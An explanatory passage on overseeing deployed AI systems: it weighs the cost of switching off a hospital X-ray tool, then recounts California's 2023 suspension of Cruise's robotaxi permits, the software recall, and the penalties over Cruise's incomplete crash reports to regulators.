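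Stopping a useful system also has a downside. If the hospital switched off the X-ray tool, about 47 patients a month with a collapsed lung would lose their place at the front of the queue. If a fault affects only one type of scanner, it would be better to exclude that type than to switch off the tool. But if the second look has broken down, the hospital may have to stop using the tool until it can staff that check again. The safety case should specify how staff will find urgent scans in the meantime.

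### How California suspended Cruise

The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023, in which a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, shows how these powers work together. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) concluded that Cruise's driverless cars were not safe for public operation and suspended the company's permits to test and deploy them, with immediate effect and no end date. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. The DMV had no power over the cars in other states, but Cruise paused its driverless service nationwide two days later.

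In November, Cruise corrected the fault by recalling the software in 950 cars and updating it so that a car would stay where it was after a similar crash. The suspension had only taken the cars off the road in California.

The DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. It said Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that the DMV had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. Cruise's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, later found that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, but that connection problems had probably kept some regulators from seeing it clearly. The staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

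Cruise's first written reports on the crash were also incomplete, leaving out the dragging. An NHTSA order requires companies to report automated vehicle crashes that involve injury, death or significant property damage. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) lists this order among the field's main safety rules. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and in a separate criminal case it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000.
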